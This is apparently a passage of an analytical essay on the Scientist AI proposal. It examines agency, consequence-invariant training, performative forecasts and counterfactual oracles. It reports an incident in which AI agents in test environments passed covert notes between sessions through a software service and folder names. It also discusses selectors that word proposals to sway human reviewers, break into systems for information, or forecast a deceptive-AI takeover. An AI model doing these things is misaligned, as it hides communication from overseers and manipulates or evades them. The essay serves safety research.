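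Raymond D accepts that agency is a spectrum and guesses that all the paper's proposals push away from it, but disagrees about how far. Raymond D thinks it is easy to turn an oracle into an agent by accident, as soon as the oracle's outputs have any consistent effect on the world, even without a feedback loop. On this view, developers can choose to create agents, but it is less clear that they can easily avoid doing so. Raymond D also expects the proposed protections to break down once systems have superhuman abilities.

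Another commenter argues that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training at the bottom of the spectrum probably produces less agency but also less ability, because agency is useful. If competition forces developers to reach a certain level of ability, say enough to cure a cancer, they may need far more computing power to get there from the bottom, and the extra computing power could bring back some of the agency. As an extreme case, the commenter describes trying random settings for a network, instead of training it, until one happened to perform well. Hardly anyone thinks that would be safer. Nobody in the exchange claims to know the net effect, and it may take experiments to find out.

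### Two formal tests

The argument so far has relied on a definition from Scientist AI's proponents. Two earlier papers offer definitions unrelated to Scientist AI, although one of those proponents, Matt MacDermott, co-wrote both.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. One can test this by changing the effects of a system's actions and checking whether its behaviour changes.

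In the case of the two greenhouse owners, the predictor's answer stays at 0.48 even though it has opposite effects on them, so the predictor isn't an agent with respect to the plant. The exception is a question whose correct answer depends on how people react to the prediction, such as "will this plant be alive next week?" when the owner is waiting for the forecast. An accurate predictor would then have to take its own influence into account, which is why the proponents want to use counterfactual queries.

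Suppose somebody sets the plant's roots in opaque resin, so that digging no longer reveals anything. Once this is in the data, the predictor forecasts the same result from digging under both theories, the expected information gain falls from 0.97 bits to zero, and the selector chooses watering instead. The pair has changed its behaviour because its actions now have different effects, so it counts as an agent on this test. An ordinary thermostat does worse, because if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold.

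Whether the predictor and the selector together count as an agent depends on whether the cycle runs. A selector that developers trained once and never updated would keep proposing to dig whether or not there was resin.

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

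Σ P(a) × log₂[Q(a) ÷ (1/n)],

where P(a) is the probability that the system chooses option a. Q(a) is the probability that an idealised goal-seeker would choose it, one that leans toward options in proportion to exp(β × utility). The strength β takes whatever value makes the total largest. The result is zero if the supposed goal doesn't help to predict the choices, and log₂ n if the system always takes a single best option. It is also zero for any goal that the system has no way of affecting.

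By this measure the predictor is highly goal-directed toward accuracy, which is harmless enough because everyone wants it to be accurate. Its score for goal-directedness toward the plant's survival is zero if nobody acts on its answers. If people act on them, the score might be slightly above zero just because true answers help people who care about plants. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence of a hidden goal.

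The pair's score depends on how strongly the selector favours high-scoring experiments. The table applies the measure to the earlier example, in which 1,000 experiments would each gain 0.1 bits and one would gain a full bit. Each selector raises the experiments' scores to a different power before sampling, and the supposed goal is information gain.

| How the selector samples | Chance of the most informative experiment | Goal-directedness (bits) |
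|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gain | 1% | 0.02 |
| Gain squared | 9% | 0.47 |
| Gain cubed | 50% | 3.98 |
| Gain to the fourth power | 91% | 8.62 |
| Always the highest gain | 100% | 9.97 |

A strictly proportional selector is barely distinguishable from one that picks experiments at random, which is good evidence for the defenders. But all five rows have the same predictor, and the 2025 design allows any of the first four. Changing one number could move the pair from nearly zero to nearly the maximum. So how much of an agent the pair is depends partly on a setting that the designers haven't yet fixed.

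The measure is based only on behaviour, and it doesn't distinguish a dangerous goal from a harmless one. A chess program that always finds the best move would get the highest possible score.

### What the label changes

Some of the dispute is about wording. Defenders who say "Scientist AI is not an agent" usually mean the predictor, while critics who call it an agent usually mean the whole cycle, including the selector. Both can be right. People could also agree on every fact about how the system works and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

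The disagreement becomes substantive when people use the word "agent" to decide what to expect from the system. Someone told that it is "non-agentic" may expect it not to push the world in any direction, and would be surprised when it kept proposing to dig up plants. Someone who hears "agent" may expect it to resist being switched off. Staying on would not raise the score of the selector described in 2025, because that score covers only what the next experiment reveals. If designers scored whole series of experiments, staying on and keeping access to the laboratory would affect the score.

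The kind of agent mattmacdermott worries about works around people who try to stop it. The pair works around physical obstacles, as with the resin, but it shouldn't work around a human reviewer. The system calculates each experiment's information gain assuming that somebody runs it, so a refusal doesn't lower the score and a persuasive description doesn't raise it. After ten refusals, a proportional selector choosing between digging and watering would still propose digging 72% of the time, and it wouldn't try to make the proposal more appealing.

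A laboratory would soon want to fix this, and the obvious way is to multiply the information gain by the chance that reviewers approve. Suppose they would approve "dig up the plant" one time in ten and "inspect the root zone" six times in ten, although both mean digging the same hole. The selector would then propose the second wording six times as often as the first. It would be choosing words for their effect on the reviewers, even though the predictor was as honest as before.

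## The reply that the system gets no feedback from the effects of its answers

If a selector's score includes the chance of approval, it learns to word its proposals to influence reviewers. The proponents of Scientist AI reply that the predictor does not learn this kind of behavior, because its training never depends on the effects of its answers. In 2025 they presented this as a set of design rules, and in 2026 they turned it into a formal requirement called consequence-invariance. Both versions suit a predictor that learns from data other people have already collected. The research cycle is a harder case because the predictor's answers help decide which data are collected next.

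### A fixed objective and no memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the effects of its actions. A greenhouse robot that gets a point whenever a wilted plant recovers can raise its reward by changing the world, whether it waters the plant or swaps it for a healthy one.

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design removes this route by fixing the training objective, the prior and the dataset in advance, so training can change only the network's parameters. If the predictor gives the wilted plant a 0.62 chance of recovery when the correct answer is 0.48, training lowers the estimate. Making more plants recover wouldn't reduce the error, because the correct answer depends on records that already exist.

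An agent that learns in a simulation doesn't interact with the outside world either, but it might still learn to tamper with its reward. Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI has no explicit reward, considers many theories instead of settling on one, and keeps no state between questions. It also answers all kinds of questions, not just those about how to reach a goal. That last difference is smaller in the research cycle, where the selector uses the predictor only to find out how much each experiment would reveal.

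The lack of memory matters because, in the 2025 account, an agent needs a lasting state to keep track of its goal, which is an arbitrary choice about what to value. The predictor starts afresh with every question, so the same question always gets the same answer. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from clues in the question, such as a mention of an earlier forecast and how people reacted to it. The designers therefore prefer not to mention the AI in the question, or to specify that it is disconnected from the world.

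But the network's parameters also last from one question to the next, so a predictor with a constant bias toward digging up plants would show the same bias each day without remembering its earlier answers. Statelessness is more useful against plans that require keeping track of progress, such as waiting until reviewers have approved nine harmless experiments before promoting a harmful one. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim only this benefit for statelessness, so the reply depends mostly on how training works.

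### Forecasting consequences without selecting for them

Training on a fixed dataset doesn't prevent feedback if developers judge the finished predictor by what happens after they release it. Suppose a developer releases two versions of a plant predictor for a month and keeps the one with the lower error. The first version predicts a 5% chance of recovery, so its users stop watering and 5% of their plants recover. The second predicts 50%, so its users keep watering and half of their plants recover. Both forecasts match what happened. But the average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first version and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly all the plants die. The developer therefore keeps the version that led to more deaths, even though nobody wanted the plants to die.

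Consequence-invariance forbids this kind of comparison. Under the 2026 requirement, the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing between saved versions must not favour a predictor because of what its released answers cause. The ban covers predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones, so the developer couldn't get around it by simulating the month and would have to use the fixed dataset for the comparison.

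The predictor can still learn about consequences. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an AI agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor could estimate how likely the patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Training penalises inaccurate estimates but does not reward the predictor if the patch works.

Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an intervention. For example, the system can be trained on a question about what would happen if it released the answer 0.48. This supposition can change the predictor's estimates about the future but must not change those about the past, and no training signal can pass from the imagined effects back to the answer that caused them.

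LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the predictor with today's assistants. It argues that a model trained to please people comes to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which leads to sycophancy and other unintended goals. If a human rater gives higher marks to flattering answers, the reward depends on how the answer affected the rater. Consequence-invariance rules out such a reward.

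Lu and Bengio conclude that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence. This is fair for the incentives that training supplies directly. The formal paper is more careful, allowing that training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if danger went along with something training does reward, such as fitting the data well. It needs a separate probability argument to limit that risk.

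Another objection is that a real network will only approximate the correct posterior. Bengio and colleagues answer that approximation errors are a reason for caution but don't bring back a reward for steering the world. This answer is reasonable for a single training run, where nothing systematically makes the errors push events in one direction.

### Keeping the forecast from changing the diagnosis

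Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. If the error depends on two numbers, training can reduce it by changing either one, which could let beliefs about the future distort beliefs about the past.

The greenhouse forecast of 0.48 equals 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4, where 0.4 is the probability of dry soil and 0.7 is how much dry soil raises the chance of recovery. If the network outputs 0.62 instead, training could correct that output. But training could also make the two numbers agree by raising the probability of dry soil to 0.6, because 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62, even though nobody had learned anything new about the soil.

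To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training objective J into two parts:

J = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Here D is the dataset, Q_past is the predictor's answers about the data and their causes, and Q_future is its answers about later events. The symbol sg means "stop-gradient", a standard operation that lets the second part use a number while treating it as a constant. The forecast's error can then no longer change the 0.4, which is fitted only to the data, so the forecast must fall to 0.48. The construction assumes that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future, so that whatever explains old cases of wilting also applies to new ones.

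A practical gap remains if one network produces both the diagnosis and the forecast, because an adjustment that lowers the forecast can also shift the diagnosis through their shared parameters. Separate networks would avoid this. There is also no particular reason for the shift to favour one outcome in the world over another, so it looks more like noise than steering. Bengio and colleagues offer the construction as one way to meet their plain-language requirement, and say they haven't analysed whether it meets the formal version.

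### What the symmetry condition rules out

Formally, the question is whether training would work the same way if interchangeable futures swapped places. If somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow, swapping heads and tails changes neither the past nor how likely each future was to begin with. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every such swap. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give heads and tails the same probability, 0.5.

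An untrained predictor would almost certainly fail the condition because of random errors, so Bengio and colleagues apply it to training. Training must treat a predictor that leans toward heads exactly as it treats its mirror image, which leans toward tails. An objective that gave credit for bringing about heads would fail because it would score the two differently. The exact Bayesian posterior passes, but so does a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything, so passing does not show that a predictor is accurate.

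Their main example is a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and its forecast affects the marker. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes correct once released, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

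Suppose the predictor steers toward 3 by forecasting a step right with probability 0.75 whenever the marker is below 3 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the marker would drift right by half a step per move and reach 3 after six moves on average. The symmetry in this example swaps left and right, so position 2 becomes −2, and a forecast of 0.75 for a step right becomes 0.25. A consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts at mirror-image positions must therefore add up to 1.

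| Marker's position | Forecast of a step right, steering toward 3 | Forecast of a step right, steering toward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The predictor fails the test when it steers toward 3, because its forecasts at −2 and 2 add up to 1.5 instead of 1. It passes when it steers toward zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero where it was, so every pair of forecasts adds up to 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A predictor would also pass if it pushed the marker away from zero on both sides, or toward whichever of 3 and −3 is nearer.

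In a variation, the marker moves around a circle and a random shift relocates it after the predictor's release. All positions are then interchangeable, so the predictor can't steer toward any of them. How much this protects depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Outside toy examples there may be few useful ones, because outcomes such as a living plant and a dead one aren't interchangeable in the way that left and right are.

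These swaps may not rule out rewarding a predictor for making the marker more predictable, though this is an inference from the example and not a point the paper makes. A predictor that always forecast a 0.75 chance of moving away from zero would make the marker easier to predict than one that always forecast 0.5, and it would pass the swap test. An objective that rewarded it for doing so could also pass, because swapping left and right doesn't change how predictable the marker is. The plain-language requirement would still forbid that reward. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work and describe the formal one as difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

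### Results that return through the data

The 2025 paper describes a static dataset with no feedback from the outside world, but also a research cycle in which experimental results enlarge the dataset. These descriptions are consistent if the dataset stays fixed during each training run and grows between runs. The 2026 paper makes this explicit. Observed consequences of the predictor's answers may be added to a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary records, but they can't affect the current run.

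Over a series of runs, then, the system does get feedback, but as evidence rather than reward. If somebody digs up the plant and finds a fungus, that finding becomes data for the next predictor whether or not the previous one predicted it, and training rewards neither predictor for the digging.

Feedback can preserve mistakes even without a reward. Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts that the plant's roots will look much the same under both theories, which lowers the estimated gain from digging from 0.97 bits to 0.02. A proportional selector would then propose digging only 5% of the time instead of 72%, so the system would rarely get the observation that could correct the mistake. Mistakes that discourage the experiments needed to correct them therefore tend to last longer than mistakes that encourage those experiments. Over many runs, this amounts to a mild form of selection by consequences,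 even though nothing in the training code ranks predictors by their effects. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from connecting the parts as the 2025 paper proposes.

If the predictor is accurate, the selector will favour experiments where data are scarce, because the posterior there is uncertain, the theories disagree about what an experiment would show, and the information gain is high. This safeguard can fail when the network is confidently wrong. Developers could reduce that risk by training each predictor from fresh random parameters, so that a mistake can't pass directly from one network to the next. They could also set aside some experiments for people to choose without the selector.

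### Whether such a dataset is neutral

The 2026 safety argument assumes that the dataset and the prior are "purely epistemic inputs", which means, among other things, that nobody picked the records so that a predictor trained on them would cause a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think such a selection would be difficult to make on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave deliberate attacks outside their analysis. They also treat the choice of which observations are recorded as causally exogenous, meaning that nothing else in their causal model causes it.

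The research cycle doesn't fit that last assumption, because earlier answers help determine which observation comes next. But it satisfies a narrower rule in the paper, that a predictor's released answers can't affect its own training data, because those answers affect only the data for later predictors.

The departure from exogeneity needn't bias the posterior. Suppose the selector, using only the recorded data, proposes digging with probability 0.72. That probability is the same whether the soil is dry or the roots have a fungus, so it multiplies the weights of both theories equally and cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Only what people find in the soil changes the posterior. This holds only if staff record every result. If they record a dig only when they find a fungus, the posterior will be wrong.

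Information gain is a good criterion for neutrality because it favours experiments that separate the theories, whichever theory turns out to be true and whoever benefits. If the predictor is honest and the selector's score has no other terms, the resulting dataset seems to satisfy the purpose of the condition. Other terms could bias the dataset. For example, if a fertiliser company also scored experiments by their commercial value, the selector might keep testing whether the product revives plants and never test whether it pollutes the groundwater. Every record could be accurate, but the predictor would learn almost nothing about the pollution.

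A dishonest predictor could produce the same gap without changing the score, by returning probabilities that make pollution tests look uninformative. The next predictor might then underestimate the danger even if it were perfectly honest about the data it received. The 2026 safety result wouldn't reveal this, because it measures danger relative to the posterior for the available data. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

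The proponents also point out that the current training run doesn't reward manipulating how future data is collected. That is a good reason not to expect a predictor to learn to do this, but it doesn't limit the damage if one does.

In a research cycle, the neutrality of each dataset depends partly on the honesty of the previous predictor. The first run can use data that people collected without the system's help, but later runs inherit any earlier faults. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each run had an independent 1% chance of producing a predictor that slants the next dataset. A project of 20 runs would then have about an 18% chance of producing at least one such predictor. A guarantee therefore has to be considerably stronger to cover a long project than to cover a single run.

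### The dataset as a memory

The predictor remains stateless when its dataset grows between runs, but over the whole cycle the dataset serves as a memory. Once somebody has dug up the plant and found a fungus, the updated selector stops proposing to dig, because there is nothing left to learn from digging. The system can therefore carry on an investigation over many steps.

According to the 2025 paper, an agent's persistent state typically stores its goals and facts about itself and its situation in the environment, and this state changes as new observations arrive. In the research cycle, the dataset records the situation and is updated with new observations. The selector's score, which also persists, contains the goal. So the predictor and selector together have much of the persistent state that the designers wanted to keep out of the predictor.

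Resetting a system after each session does little to keep sessions independent if they can all write to the same lasting storage, as an incident described by Lu and Bengio shows. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents discovered that they could leave notes for agents in other sessions through Artifactory, the service that installed software in the isolated test environment. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in July and erased the notes, the agents started writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents had tasks to complete, so the incident is not evidence that an honest predictor would do anything similar.

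The dataset would be a much worse channel for secret messages than Artifactory was. The predictor can write to it only indirectly, by influencing which experiment people run, and a choice between two experiments conveys at most one bit per cycle. The results are written as readable statements with their sources attached, so auditors can inspect them. Retraining a predictor also takes far longer than sending a message. The dataset is therefore a less dangerous form of memory than a hidden internal state.

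### Whether the selector could meet the requirement

The requirement applies to the predictor, and a selector could not satisfy the plain-language version of it. That version bans rewarding consequences, including predicted ones, and the selector's training favours proposals according to how much their results are predicted to reveal.

The selector might well pass the formal version. Suppose two identical wilted plants stand on the left and right of a bench, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Swapping them doesn't change the selector's behaviour, as the condition requires, because digging up either plant would gain the same amount of information. More generally, the swaps in the formal definition leave the theories in place and preserve all the probabilities, and information gain depends only on those. But digging and watering aren't interchangeable, so the condition doesn't restrict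 the selector's preference between them. The selector could pass and still push consistently toward digging, just as a predictor can pass while steering the marker toward zero.

Bengio and colleagues argue that any objective that rewards outcomes in the world will break the symmetry. Their argument works for outcomes that could be swapped with equally likely alternatives, such as heads and tails, but gaining information isn't that kind of outcome. Applying this to the selector is an inference from their definitions, and it suggests that a selector could meet the formal condition and still have a goal.

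The paper's closest parallel to an experiment selector is a component that learns to choose tools, such as database searches or simulations. Bengio and colleagues want "success" for such a component to mean bringing the predictor closer to the correct posterior, not achieving some effect in the world. An experiment selector does a different job, because an experiment changes the data and therefore which posterior is correct, while a calculation can only help the predictor reach the correct posterior for the data it has. Suppose the predictor is already perfect and gives dry soil the correct probability for its data, 0.4. Its training error is zero, so no tool could reduce it, but digging up the roots would still gain 0.97 bits. The 2026 predictor is trained only to match the posterior for a fixed dataset and, according to the paper, isn't trained to reduce the uncertainty that remains.

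The selector therefore has to be part of the scaffold, which the guarantee does not cover. Bengio and colleagues allow the wider system to gather information there under explicit, audited criteria. The selector can learn from the predictor's probabilities as long as no training signal from the experiments' effects reaches the predictor. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor itself through live interaction and feedback would bring back the pressure they are trying to exclude.

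A laboratory could select a predictor for its effects on the world without using reinforcement learning or changing any training code. For example, it could try out two predictors for a year and keep the one whose experiments had led to more discoveries.

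## The reply that questions can be framed to remove the system's influence

A predictor can affect events even if training never rewards it for doing so, because people act on its answers. The proponents of Scientist AI therefore also rely on how people frame the questions. If each question has only one correct answer, an accurate predictor has no freedom to steer events. When people ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, the answer's effects can't influence the prediction. These framings work well for most forecasts but less well for experiments, which people run because they want something to happen.

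### One correct answer per question

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say it is critical that the predictor has only one valid probability for each question. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden agent inside the network could give whichever one suited its goal, and training would not penalise it. A hidden agent that wanted the greenhouse owner to give up on the wilted plant would have to report less than the correct 0.48, an error that training can correct.

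The answer is unique and correct only relative to the prior the designers choose. If they chose a language with a shorter word for fungus, the fungus theory might need only one extra bit instead of two, and the same data would give 0.375 instead of 0.48. A hidden agent can't exploit this, because the designers choose the prior before training starts.

There is also a mathematical gap, which Bengio and colleagues point out. A conditional probability is a ratio:

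P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(X).

If X is impossible, P(Y | X) is zero divided by zero, which has no definite value. Training can't determine the answer, because the requirement that P(Y | X) × P(X) equal P(X and Y) becomes 0 = 0 whatever value the predictor gives. If someone asks how likely a plant is to recover given that its owner both waters it and doesn't water it today, 0.01 and 0.99 both satisfy this requirement. The proposed remedy is a guardrail that detects impossible conditions and rejects questions containing them.

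The guardrail could also reject conditions that are merely very improbable, especially if the answer could lead to harm. Suppose X has a probability of one in a million, and X and Y together have a probability of two in ten million, so the correct probability of Y given X is 0.2. If the network overestimates the second probability by three in ten million, its answer becomes 0.5. The same error would have a negligible effect on the answer if X had a probability of one half.

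This rule could cause trouble for the selector, because a precise description of a new experiment, with its doses and timings, may have a tiny probability of ever coming true. The 2025 procedure samples outcomes on the condition that somebody performs the experiment, so a guardrail that rejected improbable conditions might reject the most original proposals. Designers could avoid this by treating the experiment as an *intervention*. The system would then set the action directly in its causal model and work out what follows, instead of considering only the worlds in which the action would have happened anyway. The 2026 paper treats released answers this way, and the same should work for experiments.

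### Forecasts that make themselves true

A consistent question can still have several correct answers if people react to the forecast. Suppose a newspaper publishes the predictor's probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below one half, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and it fails with probability 0.9. Published forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 would therefore both be correct. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong, because publishing it makes the true probability 0.05.

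Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences its own outcome, and a *fixed point* if it is still correct after publication. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. People may be unable to avoid fulfilling a bad one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) notes that everyone might prefer a share price to rise, but anyone who hears a forecast that it will fall is still better off selling.

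The problem gets worse if somebody rewards the predictor for being accurate after publication. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give their own bank example, in which a forecast of p makes the probability of a bank run

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose a forecaster wants to minimize expected squared error. Forecasting 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain gives 0.054, because the run then happens with probability 0.946. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and it is also the one most likely to cause a run.

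Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is extreme, like this one, which gives some outcome a probability of zero. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that scoring rules designed to reward honesty can reward manipulation once forecasts influence events. Chan constructs alternative rules that avoid this in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

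Scientist AI's predictor shouldn't face this incentive if its training is consequence-invariant, because nobody scores it on what happens after publication. But neither the training nor the posterior determines whether the newspaper prints 0.05 or 0.9. If the predictor considers a low and a high published forecast equally likely, its unique posterior for the bank's failure is the average of 0.05 and 0.9, or 0.475. When the newspaper prints 0.475, depositors stay calm and the true probability falls to 0.05, so publishing the correct answer makes it incorrect.

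### Asking as if nobody will read the answer

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way around this called the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It can therefore earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw it.

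*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. Scientist AI would work similarly. Bengio and colleagues suggest that users ask for the probability of an event assuming that the answer has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. Developers would still have to withhold some real answers to check the system's counterfactual forecasts against events.

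In the bank example, suppose rumours are already circulating and the bank would fail with probability 0.6 if nobody published a forecast. The counterfactual query then has one correct answer, 0.6. But if the newspaper prints that answer, depositors panic and the probability rises to 0.9. Supposing that no forecast is published stops the predictor from choosing between answers, but the answer it gives can still affect the outcome. The 2025 design therefore adds a second copy of the system, which judges whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm but can't alter that answer.

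Forum critics of the 2025 paper object that a system reasoning about a world without itself will predict the real world less accurately. People want predictions so that they can act on them, and their actions change what happens. The world without the system would also differ because its chips and electricity would be used for other things and its developers would be doing other work.

A toy experiment by Armstrong and O'Rorke shows how large the loss can be. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody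 saw, but not for published ones.

So the critics are right about forecasts that people react to strongly. Their case is much weaker for the greenhouse, where predictions don't affect whether the plant's roots have a fungus.

The loss also depends on what the question supposes. Deleting one answer changes very little about the world. Supposing that the system doesn't exist changes much more, and in the research cycle it may even conflict with the data. After people run 100 experiments that the selector proposed, the dataset contains 100 results that they might never have sought without it. Those records would be very improbable in a world where the system never existed, which brings back the problem with improbable conditions. Users of the research cycle would do better to suppose only that nobody reads the next answer.

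Hubinger and colleagues are "generally pessimistic" even about that. They consider predictive models, such as language models, that people can condition only on observations. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so conditioning on their doing so might raise the model's probability that something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Suppose the model assigns a takeover a probability of one in 10,000. Suppose also that it gives people a one in 10,000 chance of ignoring its forecast if there has been no takeover, and treats this as certain if there has. Conditioning on people ignoring the forecast would then raise the probability of a takeover to about one half, so the forecast might well describe a world under hostile control.

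Hubinger and colleagues suggest having people commit in advance to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. But the model might predict that somebody had tampered with the generator. A more serious problem, they think, is that other AI systems may predict what this one would have forecast, and people may act on those predictions instead. They therefore think users would probably have to suppose a world with no powerful AI at all.

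If the predictor has learned to handle interventions correctly, they resolve the worry about takeovers. Under the 2026 rules of Bengio and colleagues, supposing a release already does not change the predictor's beliefs about the past. If withholding an answer works the same way, the probability of an earlier takeover stays at one in 10,000. Interventions help less with other AI systems that predict this one, and the 2026 paper leaves the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

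### Choosing among self-consistent answers

The 2026 paper also offers an alternative to ignoring the system's influence. For each candidate answer q, the predictor estimates how likely the event would be if the system released q. An answer is self-consistent if

q = Q(Y | X, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks an intervention. In the original bank example, 0.05 and 0.9 satisfy the equation and 0.3 doesn't. Once a question specifies which forecast the newspaper prints, it has only one correct answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. The scaffold chooses between 0.05 and 0.9, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues give a lower predicted probability of harm as an example of such a criterion, which would favour 0.05.

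The predictor has to learn how its answers affect events, but it may not learn this from ordinary historical data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data has seen no cases where its own predictions influenced the outcome, and none where they should have but didn't. Training therefore doesn't determine how the model will treat its own influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

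Sometimes no answer is self-consistent. Suppose regulators rescue the bank if the forecast probability of failure is at least one half, and otherwise do nothing. If the bank fails with probability 0.05 when rescued and 0.9 when not, every forecast is wrong. The 2026 paper says that the scaffold can release an answer that is close to self-consistent. The closest forecast is just under one half, which misses the true probability by about 0.4, while a forecast of exactly one half misses by 0.45. Under this rule, the scaffold would release the lower forecast and the bank would probably fail, although a slightly higher forecast would probably save it. Accuracy may be the wrong aim for warnings, since, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* says more generally, people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

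The scaffold could put preventing harm ahead of accuracy, or withhold the forecast. Whatever it does, somebody has to decide which outcomes it should favour. Hubinger and colleagues say that rewarding a predictor for forecasts that lead to desirable outcomes would essentially mean building an agent. Bengio and colleagues don't reward the predictor this way, but their scaffold still selects answers partly for their effects. They accept this, and want any such agency to be explicit and audited instead of hidden in the predictor.

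This reply is a good answer to people who fear that the predictor has acquired goals, but anyone who gives it partly concedes the other charge, that the complete system is an agent by construction. The concession is small when the scaffold can choose only among self-consistent answers, such as the two in the original bank example, but a selector has far more options.

### Applying the reply to experiments

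Bengio and colleagues apply these ideas to experiments in one short passage of the 2025 paper. They propose that an experiment's scope should exclude tampering with the sources of information gain. They also propose treating the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world, which is meant to keep the system from conceiving plans that alter its own code or alter the environment in unintended ways.

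Uniqueness does constrain the selector, because once the designers have fixed the posterior, the score and the sampling temperature, each experiment has one correct frequency, such as 72% for digging in the greenhouse. If two experiments have the same score, the selector should propose them equally often, whereas a maximiser could always choose the same one without lowering its score.

But a trained selector only approximates these frequencies. In the earlier example with 1,000 acceptable experiments and one unacceptable one, suppose it proposes the unacceptable experiment 2% of the time instead of 1%. The overall training error could look small, because the difference is only one percentage point. Over 100 independent proposals, however, the chance of getting the unacceptable experiment at least once rises from 63% to 87%.

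Auditors could detect this error by collecting proposals, without running any experiments. About 1,000 proposals would usually be enough to tell 2% from 1%. The task is harder if the selector writes its experiments in ordinary language. It might never produce the same description twice, so auditors would have to decide which ones refer to the same experiment. They could also overlook good experiments that the selector never proposes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network learning to sample theories can miss whole groups of good ones, and a selector could miss experiments in the same way.

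The counterfactual supposition is harder to apply to experiments. If the system supposed that nobody would run an experiment, every experiment would have zero information gain, because there would be no result to learn from. The 2025 procedure therefore supposes that somebody does run the experiment. Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle has a similar limit. Its answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people actually test the treatment in the cases where an erasure hides the answer.

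A more workable version would suppose that somebody runs the experiment for reasons unrelated to the AI's proposal. The forecast would then include the experiment's result and leave out only the influence of the recommendation. In the greenhouse example, the forecast would lose nothing. In a drug trial, it would miss the possibility that volunteers who heard an AI had chosen the drug might expect more from it and report feeling better. In both cases the experiment still has its full physical effects, including any harm.

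The score itself partly supports the exclusion of tampering. If someone connected the greenhouse's moisture sensor to a random number generator, the readings would be no better than a coin toss for telling the theories apart. An accurate estimator would therefore give this kind of tampering a low score, which gives the selector no reason to choose it.

It does give the selector a reason to favour improper ways of getting real information. Suppose a plant clinic has already tested the roots for fungus but hasn't released the result. Breaking into its computer would gain the same 0.97 bits as digging up the plant, without falsifying anything. A narrow rule against tampering wouldn't cover this. Most experiments alter the thing being studied, so a rule against altering any source of information would be too broad. It would also forbid recalibrating the sensor, adding dye to the soil or moving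 the plant to a brighter room.

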